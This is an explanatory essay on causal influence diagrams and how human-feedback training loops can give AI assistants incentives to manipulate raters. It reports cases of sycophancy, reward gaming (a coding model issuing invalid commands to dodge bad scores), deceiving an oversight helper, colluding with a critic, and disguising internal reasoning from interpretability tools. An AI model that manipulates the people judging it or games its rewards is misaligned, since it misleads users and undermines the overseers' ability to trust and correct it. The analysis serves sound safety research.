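The two concepts also differ in whether the diagram's arrows must be causal. Value of information depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't require causal arrows. Suppose a questionnaire score is correlated with susceptibility. The assistant can use the score equally well whether susceptibility causes the score or the other way round. But a change in susceptibility would alter what the assistant sees, and therefore its answer, only if susceptibility causes the score.

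### Targeted influence

An agent with both an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the human state and a response incentive on a trait gains by influencing people and adjusts its behaviour to that trait. In the running example, the ICI exists only for susceptible raters. They give the slanted answer 8.6, but would give it only 5.4 if their state were the one a plain answer produces. For other raters, the best answer is the plain one, and it scores 6.4 whichever answer determines their state, because both answers sway 10 percent of them. The response incentive on V means that the assistant slants its answer only for susceptible raters.

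An agent can have both incentives without any such targeting. It might simplify its language for raters who struggle with technical terms and separately gain by swaying everyone to the same degree. One way to check for targeting is to remove the trait's effect on how easily people are swayed and see whether the agent still responds to the trait. If a slanted answer swayed 70 percent of both groups in the running example, the assistant would slant for everyone and ignore V. As the example stands, then, the assistant responds to V only because V affects whether slanting works.

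In a longer conversation, the assistant could also find out the trait V by asking a question before it has to answer. The question would be worth asking if it lowered the average rating by less than 0.25 points. Carey shows that the graphical criterion can still rule out a response incentive at one step of a longer interaction if the agent's other decisions are treated as chance nodes. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the value-of-information test to several decisions, provided the agent never forgets anything it could still use.

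### Responses that designers want

Designers often want an agent to respond to people, for example by noticing that a student is lost or changing course when a user corrects it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) studies instructions to shut down, using the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after the user asks. For the user to stay in control, the chatbot must follow the instruction and must not inappropriately influence whether the user gives it.

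Designers would therefore want a response incentive on the instruction without an ICI on it, but that isn't sufficient, because a chatbot that always did the opposite of what the user asked would also be responding to the instruction. Carey and Everitt define obedience more strictly. The system must shut down with probability 1 when an intervention sets the instruction to "stop". They also require the human to be vigilant, which means asking for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation, given what the human knows and how the agent behaves. Removing the agent's incentive to influence the instruction doesn't guarantee vigilance, because the agent may then have no reason to keep the user properly informed.

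### Tailoring without a control incentive

Training the assistant on an objective that ignores effects through the human amounts to deleting the arrow D → H from the diagram. No path then runs from the decision D through H to the rating U, so there can be no instrumental control incentive on H. But the path V → H → U remains, the assistant still observes V, and its answer still affects the rating directly. V is therefore still a requisite observation, and the graph admits a response incentive on it.

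In the running example, the assistant no longer has an incentive to tailor its answer to V. Being swayed adds four points to either answer, and the assistant can no longer gain by changing who is swayed. The plain answer is one point better for everyone, so it is the best choice whatever the value of V.

This depends on the bonus being the same for both answers. Suppose instead that a plain answer earns 6 + 2H and a slanted one 5 + 4H, so that swayed raters prefer the slanted answer. Suppose also that 90 percent of susceptible raters and 10 percent of the rest are swayed before they read anything, and that the answer doesn't change this. Susceptible raters then give the slanted answer 8.6 on average and the plain one 7.8, while the others give the slanted answer 5.4 and the plain one 6.2. The assistant slants its answers for susceptible raters because most of them already prefer slanted answers,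 although it gains nothing by swaying them.

Removing this response incentive as well would require hiding V from the assistant, much as the university can hide applicants' high schools from its predictor. Hiding the profile alone may not be enough, because V could still influence the decision through the rater's writing style or anything else that reflects it. Hiding all these cues would also remove information the assistant needs to adapt its answers in ways users want.

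## Drawing and reading the standard human-feedback training loop

In the running example, one rater reads one answer, and the rating is the agent's utility. Real training uses many answers, and the agent usually learns from a reward model trained on people's judgments of them. Whether the agent can gain by changing anyone then depends on when people give feedback and on what the training algorithm counts as the score. An analyst has to settle these and a few other points before reading an incentive from a diagram.

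### Choices to make before drawing

The decision node can stand for a single response, a conversation or a whole policy. When an early reply can affect how a user reacts to later ones, it is safer to treat the rule that produces all the replies as the decision, so that the single-decision theorem on instrumental control incentives (ICIs) still applies. To study how a model affects its raters over several months, an analyst can make the policy the decision and draw its individual responses as chance nodes.

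It often helps to draw the human's judgment of how good the answer is as a separate node from their state and feedback. The running example merged judgment and feedback, which can hide a route to a high score. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on the heart emojis that users attach to its messages. They noticed that people often add a heart to end a conversation warmly. A friendly goodbye might therefore earn a heart without making anyone think better of the answer, and a diagram in which every path to the heart runs through the user's judgment would omit that route.

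In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues give a rule for placing arrows: a directed path should lead from one node to another if and only if an outside intervention on the first could change the second. Their diagram of reward modelling has a node for the human's preferences with no arrows into it, which encodes the assumption that the agent can't change them. Feedback depends on those preferences and on everything the agent has done so far, and later rewards depend on the feedback. The graph therefore admits an ICI on the feedback but none on the preferences. The arrow from behaviour to feedback includes any influence the agent has on the rater, and only a separate node for the rater's changeable state would show that influence explicitly. Everitt and colleagues also left out the reward model to keep the diagram simple, but including it here shows whether the reward model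 is already fixed when the agent acts.

Ratings and comparisons from the same people can create different incentives. Suppose a rater reads both answers and then says which is better. Being swayed adds four points to the score of each answer, so the plain answer stays one point ahead, and under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model about 73 percent of raters choose it. If the slanted answer instead swayed raters only in its own favour, for example by convincing them that its claims were true, it alone would gain the four points. Swayed raters would then score it 9 against the plain answer's 6 and choose it about 95 percent of the time.

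Whoever draws the diagram must also choose what period it covers. In April 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. A longer period lets users who come to regret the flattery lower the score. But it also adds a path from today's answer, through the user's lasting attitudes, to their satisfaction months later, so it can reward the model for influencing those attitudes.

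Finally, a diagram describes what a particular optimiser optimises. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses influence diagrams to represent the structure that a learning algorithm optimises, and notes that this may differ from the true causal structure. For example, a training algorithm may raise scores from a stored reward model while the company running it tests finished models on live users and keeps the most popular. In that case, only the company's choice optimises something that depends on how those users react.

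The common training arrangements differ as follows.

| Arrangement | What the optimiser counts | Path through a person the answer can affect | ICI on that person's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rate every response | Those ratings | answer → rater's state → rating | admitted |
| Reward model fitted once and frozen | The reward model's scores | none | ruled out |
| Reward model refitted each round | This round's scores | none | ruled out |
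| Reward model refitted each round | Later rounds' scores as well | answer → rater's state → comparison → next reward model → later score | admitted |
| Live users over several turns | The next reaction only | answer → user's state → next reaction | admitted |
| Live users over several turns | All reactions in the conversation | as above, and answer → user's state → later reactions | admitted |

### A person rates every response

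When the judgment is drawn as a separate node, the running example has two paths from the answer to the rating. One passes through the rater's state and then the judgment, and the other passes through the judgment alone. The state, judgment and rating all lie on paths from the decision to the utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on each. Designers want the assistant to earn better judgments, but not by influencing the rater's state.

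Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, note that a system affects the person judging it more in longer interactions. However, they also note that the incentive to influence that person exists even in a single step, such as when someone reads a post and decides whether to like it.

The training algorithm will settle on the slanted answer if it tries both answers and repeats whichever gets more reward. This requires no foresight and no model of the rater.

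Ordinary supervised learning has no such path, because the labels don't depend on the system's answers. A photograph of a dog keeps its label whatever the system calls it. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with a system that predicts share prices and is graded on the price a week later. Traders can read the forecast before then, so it can affect its own grade. If they trust a forecast that a company's shares will be worthless, the forecast could bankrupt the company and so receive a perfect score.

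### A reward model fitted once and frozen

Suppose the developers collect all their ratings first. They show raters plain and slanted answers from an early version of the assistant, fit a reward model to the results and never update it. The reward model's only input is the text of an answer, so its best prediction is the average rating for each kind, 6.4 for plain answers and 7.8 for slanted ones. The developers then train the assistant on these predictions with no rater present.

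In the diagram, a chain runs from the past answers through the past raters' states and ratings to the reward model, and from there to the score. The assistant's new answer also has an arrow to the score, but it affects nothing earlier in the chain. The diagram can also include the person who will eventually read the answer. The answer may well change that person, but no arrow leads from them to the score. The graph therefore admits no ICI on the state of the past raters or the reader.

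The assistant still slants its answers because the scores it trains on include the points the slanted answer gained by swaying past raters. The table compares this assistant with one that learns from live ratings.

| | Live ratings | Frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the plain answer | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Score of the slanted answer | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Score of the slanted answer, with the current reader left as the plain one would leave them | 5.4 | 7.8 |
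| ICI on the current reader | yes | no |
| Best answer if readers could no longer be swayed | plain | slanted |

Both assistants give the slanted answer, and both sway 70 percent of their readers, but they would behave differently if people learned to see through the slant. Live ratings would then fall to 5 for the slanted answer and 6 for the plain one, and further training on those ratings would switch the assistant to plain answers. The frozen scores would not change, so the assistant trained on them would keep giving slanted answers even after they stopped swaying readers.

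An assistant with no ICI may therefore still influence people. Here the missing ICI means only that the assistant's score doesn't depend on what happens to its current readers. A test for intention wouldn't detect an intent to influence the reader either, because the slanted answer would keep the same scoring advantage if the reader's state were guaranteed. The past raters' states still have positive value of control, because the reward model would give higher scores if every past rater had been swayed. But the ratings are already in, so no new answer can affect them.

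Better statistics would not fix this. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the texts a rater sees as the treatment, like the drug in a medical trial, and the rater's recorded choice as the outcome. They show that the recorded choices reveal the causal effect of the texts under three assumptions. Each recorded choice must be the one the rater would make on seeing those texts. Nothing unobserved may influence both which texts raters see and what they prefer. Every combination of texts must have some chance of appearing.

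The assumption about unobserved influences can easily fail when users write their own prompts. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, which draw answers full of jargon, and experts also like such answers more than other people do. Something similar could happen with the susceptible raters introduced earlier. If only they saw slanted answers and everyone else saw plain ones, the reward model would learn scores of 8.6 and 6.4 and exaggerate the advantage of slanting. Showing answers at random would lower the slanted score to 7.8, the true average effect of showing someone a slanted answer, which includes the effect of swaying them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's diagrams have a node for the rater's background but none for a state that the answer can change, so the slanted answer would still have the higher score even if all their assumptions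 were met.

Han and colleagues built a reward model much like the one in this example. They took a million chatbot messages, marked which ones had received a heart, and trained a classifier to predict the chance of a heart from the conversation so far and the chatbot's reply. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, which differed only in how much weight they gave this prediction alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent over the version with no weight, and a larger one raised it by 28 percent. The larger weight also lowered the helpfulness score more than the small one did.

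Training pushed too far produced replies that kept ending with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" No live user scored these replies during training. The reward model most likely scored farewells highly because hearts were especially common around them in the old conversations. The counts don't show whether warm replies changed the earlier users' moods or whether those users simply liked them.

### Refitting the reward model in repeated rounds

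Developers can also keep collecting feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing a version, the team sampled conversations from it and asked trained annotators to rank alternative replies by how engaging they were. The team refitted its reward models to these rankings, used them to train the next version, and repeated the process. Other models predicted how users would behave, but the team found these signals noisy. It ended up using only two of them, the chance that a user would continue within ten minutes and the chance of a thumbs-up, to help select training examples.

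This loop adds a path from a reply to the next round's scores. The reply can change an annotator's state, which can change the ranking, and the ranking shapes the next reward model, which assigns those scores. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call influence over how a reward function is trained or updated "feedback tampering".

Whether the path creates an incentive depends on whether the optimiser counts scores from later rounds. Training in any one round raises the score from the current reward model, and people supplied all of that model's training data before the round began. An optimiser that counts only this score has the same diagram as in the frozen case, which rules out an ICI on the annotators. If the optimiser also counted the scores of later rounds, its diagram would include the whole path and would admit an ICI on the annotators' state, their rankings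 and the next reward model. The reward-modelling diagram in the paper on safety frameworks is of this second kind, because its agent acts while feedback is still coming in and maximises the sum of its rewards.

Even when each round of training optimizes only its own scores, the assistant can become better at swaying people over several rounds. Suppose a heavily slanted answer earns 4 + 4H and sways everyone who reads it, so raters would give it 8. The first reward model was not trained on anything like it and may give it a low score. If a few such answers appear by chance in the second round's samples, raters give them 8, the refitted reward model ranks them above the ordinary slanted answer at 7.8, and the next round of training makes them common. No round of training had a path through a rater, yet the assistant now sways everyone instead of 70 percent. The actor-critic systems mentioned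 earlier work the same way.

Developers optimise too. Nie and colleagues tested new versions on randomly chosen users for seven days at a time, and seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 percent in their measure of breadth and 19.4 percent in their measure of depth. If a team keeps the versions that do well in such tests, the decision in its diagram is which model to keep, and the utility is engagement. That diagram has a path through the state of live users, although the diagram for the training algorithm has none. The path shows only that changing users is one way to raise engagement. People may also spend longer with a chatbot because it has become better company.

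### Live users over several turns

When a system learns from the reactions of the people it is talking to, each reply can affect the user's state, which can carry over into later turns. An early reply can therefore affect reward through the user's immediate reaction, or by leaving them in a state that makes their later reactions more favourable. It can also change what the user asks next, perhaps towards questions the system can easily answer well.

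A two-turn version of the running example shows how much later turns can matter. Suppose being swayed adds only one point to a rating. In a single exchange, the plain answer then wins 6.1 to 5.7. Now suppose the assistant answers twice, the user rates both answers, and a user who has been swayed stays swayed.

| First answer | Second answer | First rating | Second rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
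| plain | plain | 6.1 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| plain | slanted | 6.1 | 5.7 | 11.8 |
| slanted | plain | 5.7 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| slanted | slanted | 5.7 | 5.7 | 11.4 |

An assistant trained on the total does best by slanting its first answer and giving a plain second one. It loses 0.4 points on the first answer but gains 0.6 on the second because users have become more generous. If training credits each answer only with the rating that immediately follows it, the assistant answers plainly both times. The graph admits an ICI on the user's state in both cases, but only training on the total makes it worth accepting a lower rating now to change the user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* makes the general point that a system optimising the sum of its rewards has an incentive to influence future user states so that later rewards are easier to obtain.

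The coding company Cursor runs a fast loop of this kind. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor releases a version of its coding model Composer to users, turns their responses into reward signals, adjusts the model and releases the result, as often as every five hours. The data comes almost entirely from the version being trained. Training therefore reinforces any behavior of the current model that is followed by good reactions, including behavior that gets those reactions by changing the user.

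The two failures that Jackson and colleagues report involved other causal paths. The team at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. A diagram that contains only the user and the reward would not show the first failure. It needs another node for whether an example counts, which the model's behaviour can affect.

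Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live loop, because people trying to get work done notice when the model fails. That seems right for broken code, but it is less reassuring when the model's influence makes people more satisfied with poor work, because they then see no problem to report.

### Giving the rater a helper

A rater who can't judge an answer alone might do better with an AI helper that points out errors or warns of manipulation. Ward and colleagues draw this arrangement, known as scalable oversight, by adding a node for the helper's advice. The answer affects the advice, which affects the rater. The original path from the answer through the rater to the feedback remains, so the graph still admits an ICI on the rater. It also admits an ICI on the advice, because the agent can score better by deceiving the helper.

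The helper can still change what the agent does. In the running example, a slanted answer scores higher than a plain one if it sways more than 35 percent of raters. Suppose the helper flags the slanted answer, and only 30 percent of raters who see the warning are swayed. The slanted answer then scores 6.2, below the plain answer's 6.4. When the helper misses the slant, 70 percent of raters are swayed, as before. Slanting becomes the better choice again if the helper misses more than one slanted answer in eight. The assistant therefore has an incentive to find slants the helper can't detect, which puts the helper under pressure that used to fall on the rater alone.

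Whether the diagram shows this depends on how detailed it is. In the paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues considered a scheme in which earlier AI systems help people evaluate later ones. They treated the helpers as part of the process that generates feedback, because separate nodes seemed to complicate the diagram without adding much insight. A diagram drawn this way can't show an incentive to deceive the helpers. Ward and colleagues drew the helper separately and found such an incentive.

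In AI safety via debate, another form of assistance, two systems argue for rival answers and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. Each system's statements affect its reward only through the user's judgment. Each has a strong incentive to expose its opponent's misleading arguments, but both are rewarded for persuading the user, and Everitt and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the winning answer is correct.

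Ward and colleagues worry that the critic could also collude with the learner it is meant to criticise, so that the two manipulate the rater together. This might happen even if each cares only about the current step, provided their reasoning accounts for how one system's policy affects what the other learns.

A system may gain by influencing someone who never rates it. *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2021) considers several AI systems that learn from different people. One system could influence another system's user, changing the objective that other system learns and how it then behaves. The path to the first system's reward runs through both that user and the other system.

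### Letting the rater see inside the model

Interpretability tools, which translate a network's internal workings into something people can read, might let a rater penalise an answer because the model was planning to mislead them. Ward and colleagues draw this much like the helper, except that the advice is now an interpretation of the network's internals, which also produce the behaviour the rater sees. The path through the rater again stays open.

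Whether the agent can have an ICI on the interpretation depends on what counts as the decision. If the decision is the visible behaviour, no path leads from it to the interpretation, so the graph rules out an ICI. If the decision is the internals, the interpretation lies on a path from them to the feedback, and the agent may have an incentive to disguise its reasoning so that the tool reports something harmless. Ward and colleagues choose the internals because, if people gave feedback differently, training would change the network's weights and activations but not the way internals produce behaviour.

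The new incentive also requires that the interpretation affect the score. If the developers use the tool only to inspect the finished model, and its output never affects a rating, the interpretation has no path to the utility during training. Training then gives the model no incentive to fool the tool. But if the developers reject models that look bad under inspection and train replacements until one passes, this selection restores the path.

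### Which loops laboratories use

Company accounts from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe mixtures of training methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that paid crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Their preferences could train either a reward model that is then frozen or one that is refitted as new versions appear. Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the statement and also discusses reinforcement learning tasks in which the grader may be another language model or a fixed automatic rule. Such tasks have no human rater to influence, although a model can still learn to exploit the grader.

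Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data among the material used after the initial training and states that the company trains AI models on users' chats with its Gemini apps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers have to disclose the use of such data under a European Union template. The training loop depends on how the company uses the chats. If a model learns to imitate text from old chats, users' reactions don't enter its score, but if the company turns those reactions into rewards, there can be a causal path from the model's outputs through the user to its reward.

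According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models by reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources, and for the April 2025 ChatGPT update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It didn't explain how it turned the thumbs into a reward. If it fitted a reward model to stored reactions, training had no path to reward through the people who would later use the update, but ChatGPT could still have learned to flatter them from the reactions of earlier users.

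The decision to release the update did have a path through live users. OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of people and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

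## Deciding which influence on the human to rule out

An instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the human state can lead an assistant to teach people as well as to deceive them. Suppose that H = 1 in the running example means that the rater has understood a difficult point, instead of being swayed by an answer. A thorough explanation gets the point across to 70 percent of raters and a short one to 10 percent. Raters who understand add four points, and all raters take one point off the thorough explanation for its length. The expected ratings are again 7.8 and 6.4, the ICI on H is the same, and the assistant again chooses its answer in order to change the rater. A reader couldn't tell from the diagram and its numbers alone whether the assistant was teaching or manipulating.

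Some systems are designed to have this kind of influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of a reinforcement learning system that chooses the order of maths exercises. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

Influencing raters can also improve their feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers reworded the question they asked raters, trying to make the raters' choices better fit the model that converts choices into rewards. With one wording, training on the resulting choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often than training on a control group's choices. A wording based on regret did not consistently improve results. However, the influence in this study came from the designers rather than the agent.

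### Why designers can't remove the whole path

A rater has to take in an answer before judging it, so designers can't prevent the answer from influencing the rater. They can, however, design the objective so that the assistant gets no credit for effects that pass through the rater. Which effects still count then depends on what the node H represents.

In the running example, H represents only whether the rater has been swayed. Everything else that happens in the rater's mind, such as following the argument or spotting a mistake, is part of the direct arrow from the answer to the rating. If H represented the rater's whole state of mind after reading, there would be no direct arrow, because an answer can affect a rating only through the rater. An objective that ignored every effect through H would then give every answer the same score, which would be 6.4 with the plain answer as the baseline.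 Designers therefore have to protect one part of the human state and leave the rest open to influence.

### Delicate and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues call the part that needs protection "delicate". A delicate state is subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Leaving such a state out of the reward function doesn't protect it, because it may still affect something the reward depends on.

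Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state may be subtle. The examples in the table apply each reason to people who judge an AI system's output.

| Reason | Why a reward is hard to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not ordered | No ethical ranking of the possible values exists, or writing one down would be wrong | A rater's political views, which an assistant's answers might shift |
| Vague | A ranking may exist, but we don't trust the designers to describe it | How far a rater should trust the assistant on each topic |
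| Unenforceable | Changing the state can disable the penalty for changing it | A rater's own standards, since a rater who has come to like flattery no longer marks it down |
| Illegal | The law may forbid rewarding influence on the state | Traders' opinions of a share, since moving them deliberately may be market manipulation |
| Structural | The designers choose to leave the state out so that it can serve another purpose | Users' confidence in the assistant, which a separate team uses to check its performance |

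Removing the incentive to control a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. A state can be both manipulable and stable. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling and even rough use. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people manage to think critically despite many competing influences.

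In the running example, the slanted answer shows that raters are manipulable. Their stability depends on how they respond when the assistant chooses its answers for reasons other than swaying them. The plain answer still sways one rater in ten, and an assistant that aimed only to be concise or entertaining might sway more. A single harmful case shows that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues regard stability as an empirical matter of degree that is hard to prove.

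### From no incentive to no manipulation

Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent with no incentive over the delicate state as one that does not intend to influence it. In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward and colleagues add that such an agent isn't manipulative, if manipulation means intentional and covert influence. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. An agent intentionally influences a state only if it has an incentive to control that state.
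2. An agent that is optimal for an objective has the incentives found in that objective's diagram, even if the real world contains other causal paths.
3. The diagram of the modified objective has no path from the decision through the protected state to the utility.
4. Manipulation is intentional and covert influence.

The first three imply that the agent doesn't intend to influence the protected state, and adding the fourth implies that it doesn't manipulate the person through that state.

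The argument requires only that an agent has an incentive over any state it intentionally influences. Ward and colleagues support this in their paper on intention by proving that an agent can't intend to influence a variable unless the variable lies on a path from the decision to the utility. Farquhar and colleagues assume the converse, that an agent which has an incentive over a state, and influences it, does so intentionally. That assumption is too strong, because when being swayed added only one point to a rating, there was an ICI on the rater and the plain answer swayed some raters, but the assistant didn't choose that answer in order to sway them. Ward and colleagues also correct the earlier definition of intention that Farquhar and colleagues relied on, which allowed an agent to intend outcomes that it didn't believe it could influence.

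The result covers only what lawyers call direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome. Indirect intent extends to almost certain side effects of what the agent wants. When Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, he indirectly intends to destroy Alice's car. An assistant that could predict that its answer would sway most readers might likewise indirectly intend to sway them, even if it gained nothing by doing so.

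The premise about the objective's diagram is hard to establish for a real system, because what an agent intends depends on how it represents the world. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend that death, because in his picture of the world the pedestrian was someone else. The argument assumes that training on an objective without the path gives the agent a picture of the world in which it can gain nothing through the protected state. A trained system could have learned a different picture, so researchers test intentions through behaviour.

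### Testing the definition of manipulation

Defining manipulation as intentional makes the argument's conclusion easier to reach. The assistant that kept slanting its answers after training on a frozen reward model doesn't intend to sway its current readers, so by this definition it isn't manipulating them, even though it sways 70 percent of them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* cites a looser view from the philosophical literature, that a manipulator only needs to have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. By that definition, this assistant could well be manipulative.

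One reason to keep intent in the definition is that, without it, a system that stumbled on a harmful trick once while trying actions at random would count as manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) supports including intent because it separates incidental manipulation from a systematic pattern. But the frozen-reward assistant's slanting is systematic, even though it isn't aimed at the people it now affects. So a lack of intent towards the current reader doesn't show that the influence is incidental.

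Covertness is supposed to separate manipulation from teaching. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* classes influence that people know about as persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and as coercion if they don't. A student who asks for a lesson knows about the influence and assents to it. But the diagram has the same path through the student's beliefs whether or not the student knows about the influence, so neither an ICI nor an intention to change those beliefs shows that the influence is covert.

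It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of for influence to count as covert. They might not know how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or even that a system is operating. One reader of the Working Group's post objected that anything can play on the biases of the wrong person, which makes "covert" a subjective label. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

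*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by an AI system more specifically, as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. The study measures the effect by how far users' beliefs shift. A good lesson also shifts beliefs, so a shift alone doesn't show that the influence was manipulative.

Removing the incentive to influence a person's beliefs is therefore only a rough way to remove manipulation. It also removes the reward for open teaching, and it leaves unintended influence in place.

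### Can designers split the human state?

The main objection to protecting only part of the human state is that beliefs, preferences and attitudes may be too entangled to separate. A diagram needs distinct nodes for them, but *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that the boundary between a person's preferences and beliefs is hard to draw cleanly. The system's internal representations may not follow that boundary either.

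In a simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues protect users' preferences from the system's influence but allow it to build users' loyalty, because they consider earning loyalty through good service acceptable. Designers of an assistant that answers questions might instead want to protect users' trust, so that the assistant can't raise its ratings merely by sounding trustworthy, while still rewarding it for helping people understand.

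Suppose a rating equals 4, plus 2 if the rater feels they understand the topic, plus 3 if they trust the assistant. The assistant can choose among three answers.

| Answer | Feel they understand | Trust the assistant | Expected rating | With trust protected | With both protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful explanation | 80% | 40% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Confident assertion | 30% | 90% | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
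| Neat but false story | 90% | 40% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

The protected columns fix the rater's state at what the careful explanation would have produced. Protecting trust removes the confident assertion's lead, which it had only because it made people trust the assistant. But the false story now scores highest, because it leaves more people feeling that they understand. If the designers protect that feeling too, all three answers score 6.8 and the assistant has no incentive to explain anything.

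The rating depends on whether people feel that they understand, while the designers care whether they really do. If someone knows the correct answers, the designers can ask raters test questions and reward correct answers, so factual understanding isn't very subtle and can be left open to influence. But the designers most need human judgment on disputed or difficult questions, where they have no such check and therefore no reliable way to reward real understanding without also rewarding a false sense of it.

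Understanding and trust also affect each other. Someone who checks an explanation and finds it sound has good reason to trust the assistant more, but an objective that protects trust gives the assistant no credit for this or for trust won by sounding confident. Trust also affects understanding, since people accept many facts only because they trust the source. The objective would therefore have to use an estimate of what raters would have understood at their baseline level of trust. If it used the understanding they reported after reading a confident answer, it would still reward some of the effect of that confidence.

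Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can be unclear how to divide reality into nodes, that psychological states are hard to observe, and that deciding what counts as delicate is ethically complicated.

### Whose preferences should count

Even with a perfect split, designers would still have to decide which version of a person should judge the results. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set of cognitive states, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$. The cognitive state θ includes anything about the person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.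 The AI system's actions can change this state.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and three steps of doing nothing score 30, so the system does best by converting him. If all three steps are scored by his original preferences, converting him scores −300.

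Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every reward function the person could come to have. Designers then have to choose whose evaluation counts. The table shows what is optimal under eight possible objectives for Bob, over several steps, and for Derek. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one, and his AI assistant can motivate him to pursue poetry or leave him alone.

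| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | convert | leave alone |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | convert | motivate |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | leave alone | motivate |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | leave alone | motivate |
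| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, with the AI forbidden to alter how they develop | leave alone | leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, counting only the next step | leave alone | motivate |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen by the designers | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each of which must find the policy at least as good as inaction | leave alone | leave alone |

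Carroll and colleagues place the proposal by Farquhar and colleagues closest to the natural shifts reward. Derek's case shows a harm that objective can miss. Without the AI he would go on wanting to be a poet, so the objective favours motivating him to become one, and he ends up disliking his life. The system gains nothing from the change in his preferences, which is a side effect of his becoming a poet. Carroll and colleagues still call this an incentive for influence. Their term is broader than the ICI because it applies whenever every optimal policy changes how a person's preferences develop, compared with inaction.

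Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone, which seems right in their cases but less so in Diana's. She is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once nudged, she has more energy and is glad of it. Carroll and colleagues give her example exactly the same mathematical structure as Bob's, including the rewards, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. An objective that depends only on this structure has to treat the two alike. So even a structural causal influence model with every number filled in would not be enough to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence.

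A fuller model might record whatever difference between the cases the two descriptions leave out, but Carroll and colleagues answer that eliciting everything relevant would be very hard in practice. Separating beliefs from preferences wouldn't remove the value judgment either. If designers then scored each answer as the person would rate it with correct beliefs, they would still be choosing which evaluations count.

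The argument matters only where a person's possible preferences favour different policies, since otherwise designers don't have to choose between them. The examples are also deliberately simple, and flaws in eight objectives don't prove that every other objective has them. The comparison of Bob and Diana is more general, because it applies to any objective that uses only the information in the model.

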